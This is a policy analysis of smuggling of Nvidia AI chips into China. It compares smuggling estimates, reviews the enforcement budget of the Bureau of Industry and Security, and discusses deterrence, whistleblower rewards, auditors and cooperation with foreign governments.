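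The most thorough estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research organisation Epoch AI. It estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The number of smuggled chips is lower, at about 466,000, because many are more powerful than an H100.

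Epoch's researchers estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, they added up public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might handle in a year (about 200 to 12,000), which gave a median of 700,000.

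The two results are reassuringly close, but both rest on guesses. The most important guess is how much smuggling is detected. Epoch assumes about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 (60 in a footnote), partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smugglers may be much easier or harder to catch than tax evaders.

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine tenths of Epoch's list of allegations. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of its chips, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the list shrinks by more than a third.

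Other reports suggest the total could be higher. Grunewald relays a claim from two people who know the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is half of Epoch's central count, though Megaspeed may have bought some of these chips.

Earlier estimates offer less independent support than they seem to. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which it admitted were probably unreliable because sellers can advertise chips they do not have. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to 2025, and Epoch used CNAS's method to count sellers, so it is not surprising that the three estimates roughly agree.

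Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $30,000 a chip, the gap would be worth about 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, because importing countries usually record where goods were made and exporting countries record where they are going, so servers that travel through a third country can appear in only one country's figures. The gap also excludes any chips smuggled by routes other than Malaysia.

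A count based on individual shipments gives a far smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. It counted only chips named in the documents, so it would have missed any that smugglers declared as "adapters".

The December hearings did not establish how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire argues that finding this out was their most important purpose, and that Huang could not or would not say. The US government may have better figures that it keeps secret, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that it does.

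### The share that reaches court

In most of the cases on Epoch's list, the chips work out to $25,000 to $38,000 each before the smugglers' markup. At $30,000 each, the 466,000 chips in Epoch's figure would have cost about $14 billion.

The three largest American cases in which servers allegedly reached China are those of Super Micro, Lui and Hsu. Together they come to about $970 million, or 7 per cent of Epoch's central estimate of the total, if we count only the $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China. They come to nearly $3 billion, or 21 per cent, if we count all $2.5 billion of servers that Super Micro's customer bought. Across Epoch's full range, the share could be anywhere from 3 to 47 per cent.

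Even that range is less reliable than it looks. Most of the sums are allegations, and Hsu's $160 million includes failed exports. Epoch counts only 1,776 of his company's chips as having reached China, which at $30,000 each would be worth $53 million. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips, Lui's servers allegedly included gaming cards as well as A100s and H100s. Some of those servers may also have shipped before 2024 or after 2025. Investigators tend to reconstruct shipments months or years later, so more charges over shipments from 2024 and 2025 are likely. Epoch's total also depends partly on its assumption about detection, so dividing the sums by that total cannot test the assumption.

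A case can also come to court long after the chips have gone. Punishing the smuggler eventually is enough for deterrence, but keeping computing power out of China requires agents to stop the shipment, which they seem to do much less often.

### BIS's money and staff

BIS has few people for this work. It received $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions, with 25 officers posted abroad (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said they had more cases and leads than they could handle.

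Enforcement staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforce controls on every kind of commercial technology, including machine tools and aircraft parts. If each of the 25 officers abroad visited one site a week, BIS would make about 1,250 visits a year across all of these technologies.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
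| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 25 | 65 |

The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* shows that the House spending bill included the full $450 million. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on 13 May, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill also funds many other agencies, so the close vote is weak evidence about support for BIS. The full House, the Senate and the president still had to approve the bill.

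Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which is far more than the enforcement unit costs. But most of the recent money came from a few large settlements, and the ones Kessler listed concerned chipmaking equipment, design software and car electronics. Agents who spend two years catching a front company with no money will not cover their cost through fines, though their work may be just as useful.

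BIS may also be underusing its power to impose fines. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the agency is reluctant to fine companies without evidence that they knew of a violation, even though the law allows fines for honest mistakes.

### What a smuggler stands to gain and lose

A penalty deters a purely calculating person if the chance of punishment times the loss is greater than the chance of escaping times the gain. If *p* is the chance of punishment, the expected result of the crime is:

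(1 − *p*) × gain − *p* × loss

Suppose a broker in Houston buys twenty B300 servers for $10 million with a Chinese customer's money. Epoch says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, so he charges $15 million. After spending $1 million on shipping, storage and helpers, he keeps $4 million.

Suppose a convicted smuggler forfeits his profit, loses another $1 million in savings and spends four years in prison. If he would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison, he loses $5 million beyond the forfeited profit. His customer bears the loss of any servers that agents seize.

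Suppose a woman accepts $200 to buy a pistol for a felon. She has a 1 per cent chance of being punished with a year in prison and a criminal record, which would be as bad for her as losing $100,000.

| Case | Gain | Loss | Chance of punishment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | $4 million | $5 million | 25% | $1.75 million gain |
| Broker, with sentences twice as long | $4 million | $9 million | 25% | $0.75 million gain |
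| Broker, with twice the chance of punishment | $4 million | $5 million | 50% | $0.5 million loss |
| Gun buyer | $200 | $100,000 | 1% | About $800 loss |

Apart from the markup, these numbers are invented, but they show why the chance of punishment matters so much for the broker. Doubling his sentence makes the crime less attractive but still worthwhile, while doubling the chance of punishment makes it no longer worthwhile because he is also less likely to keep the $4 million. Real smugglers probably discount a distant prison sentence even more than in this example, since investigations often take years.

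The 25 per cent is Epoch's guess at the share of smuggling that is detected. The chance that a broker is punished for any one order is probably lower, partly because some smugglers whom investigators identify never face trial. But few brokers stop at one order. If the chance of punishment were 5 per cent per order, a broker who filled twenty orders would have a 64 per cent chance of being punished at some point, and the investigation might then uncover the earlier orders.

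The gun buyer already has far more to lose than to gain, even though her chance of punishment is tiny. But people who buy guns for others under pressure, or without knowing that it is a crime, don't weigh the risk of punishment against the gain, so a longer maximum sentence would do little to deter them.

### Whom heavier penalties reach

Heavier penalties have the most effect on established companies that need to keep trading with the United States. Gerut reports that in February 2026, BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The fine was twice the value of the goods, which is normally the maximum. The company can afford the fine, and other equipment makers will have noticed it.

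American residents like the Houston broker can also be imprisoned, but a $20 million fine does little to deter someone who has $1 million and couldn't pay most of it.

A buyer in China faces much less risk of punishment. Epoch notes that selling American export-controlled chips is not illegal there, and China will not extradite its own citizens to the United States. The company that uses the chips may also not be the one that bought them. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. According to the filings, the distributor got them from a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, an American penalty on the distributor would hardly affect Moonshot, which could rent from someone else.

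Nvidia says it refuses to service smuggled systems, which would be a small penalty for their users. It calls diversion "a recipe for failure" because the systems are so large and complex. The lack of service must lower the price of smuggled chips somewhat, but Chinese buyers are still willing to pay well above the normal price for them.

Penalties therefore have to work mainly by deterring the intermediaries between Nvidia and Chinese buyers. This could reduce smuggling, because a Chinese company can't easily buy B300s without someone to order them on its behalf. But if some brokers drop out, the markup on smuggled chips will rise and attract others.

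### Paying informants

Insiders could raise the chance of detection without BIS inspecting more sites. The Houston investigation grew partly out of a logistics company's tip and an employee's photographs. Outsiders have also found violations that the government missed. According to Lawfare, the research firm TechInsights discovered that TSMC appeared to have made a chip for Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. TSMC then reported the violation, but millions of chips had already gone to China.

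The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people for such information. Someone who voluntarily gave BIS original information leading to a penalty would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). It was still pending in the House on 11 June, when whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) appeared.

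The proposed chip programme is modelled on the reward programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says the SEC's programme has helped to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. IAPS expects the chip programme to pay for itself too, because the rewards would come out of fines.

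That arrangement would work best against large companies. On a $252 million fine, an informant would get between $25 million and $76 million, enough to make up for a ruined career. But if BIS could collect only $500,000 from a front company, the reward would be $50,000 to $150,000, and a smuggler making $4 million could easily pay an employee more than that to keep quiet. Congress could fix this by setting a minimum reward or by basing rewards on the value of the chips that agents seize.

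The programme would also bring in bad tips from rivals and people hoping for money. With 299 enforcement positions, BIS might struggle to sort through them. The bill still seems worth passing, because conspirators would have to worry that any colleague they message might report them.

### Auditors and foreign governments

Avellar and Grunewald argue that even a $450 million budget would not fully make up for BIS's shortage of resources, so they favour private auditors accredited by BIS. Auditors could visit many more data centres than BIS can, and the companies would pay for the audits.

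The auditor needs to be independent of the seller. Grunewald reports that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators to look for Megaspeed's servers, but two of the eight said they did not have any. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, but an accredited auditor would risk its accreditation over a mistake like that. An auditor that gets its business from the companies it inspects also has reason to be lenient, so BIS should choose the auditor or repeat a sample of its visits.

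Auditors would also help if they shared their findings. McGuire says Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, yet Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

Foreign governments can take steps that BIS and private auditors can't, such as searching a warehouse in Penang or arresting its owner. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends that BIS coordinate with foreign governments, particularly in Southeast Asia.

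Judging by public cases, Singapore has done the most of the governments in the region. It detained Alice Huang and is prosecuting the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners there. It accuses him of running a smuggling operation, and he has pleaded not guilty. Epoch's list puts that case at about 10,000 chips worth $250 million, more than the Houston case.

Taiwan has brought the Keelung prosecution, and Gerut reports that BIS can now hire an export control officer in Taiwan. That officer could pass information to Taiwanese prosecutors.

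Malaysia could start with the gap in its trade figures. Its customs service knows which companies import servers, and could ask those with no data centre of their own where the servers went. But data centres bring Malaysia a lot of investment, and it gains little directly from enforcing another country's export controls. The new American licence requirement gives it more reason to enforce them, since a good record might get the requirement lifted. For that to work, BIS would have to say what it wants Malaysia to do. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the November rule gives no country-by-country evidence for why it chose those five.

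### Is smuggling too small to be worth policing?

BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 AI chips, nearly twice Epoch's count of smuggled ones, and some sceptics think that smuggling hardly matters when the United States lets China get chips in other ways. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had actually entered mainland China under the new policy by November, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. Licensed sales and smuggling may also overlap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that some of Nvidia's licence requests relied on companies that might be fronts for smuggling.

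Licences also exclude the best chips. Epoch estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, which China had no realistic lawful way to buy.

The comparison with renting is stronger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the worldwide commercial rental market offers the equivalent of about nine million H100s, roughly fourteen times Epoch's figure for smuggling. Chinese companies rent only part of that, but they could have rented much more. Some evidence also suggests that they switch between smuggling and renting. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI companies dodge U.S. chip curbs* relays reports that when smuggling became harder, partly because of American pressure, Chinese engineers began taking their data abroad to use chips there.

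Enforcement against smuggling probably matters more than it did a year ago, because BIS now restricts large rentals of AI chips. Before November 2026, a sceptic could fairly say that catching smugglers mostly led Chinese buyers to rent chips instead. The restriction weakens that argument, and it also makes smuggling more attractive.

The other objection is cost, but the extra $179 million for BIS's enforcement unit is small compared with the roughly $7 billion of chips that smugglers may have been moving each year. Congress acknowledged in the 2018 export-control statute that controls imposed by one country on widely available goods "generally are less effective". That is a good reason not to spend much on tracking the cheap microcontrollers that turn up in Russian missiles. Advanced AI chips are much easier to control because they come from very few companies and cost tens of thousands of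 dollars each.

But BIS has no good way to show that the extra money works. If seizures double, agents may have become better at finding chips, or smuggling may have increased. Random checks would give a more useful number. If BIS asked to see 1,000 chips chosen at random from those exported to Southeast Asia and owners could not account for 30 of them, it could estimate that about 3 per cent were missing, then repeat the check a year later to see whether that share had fallen.
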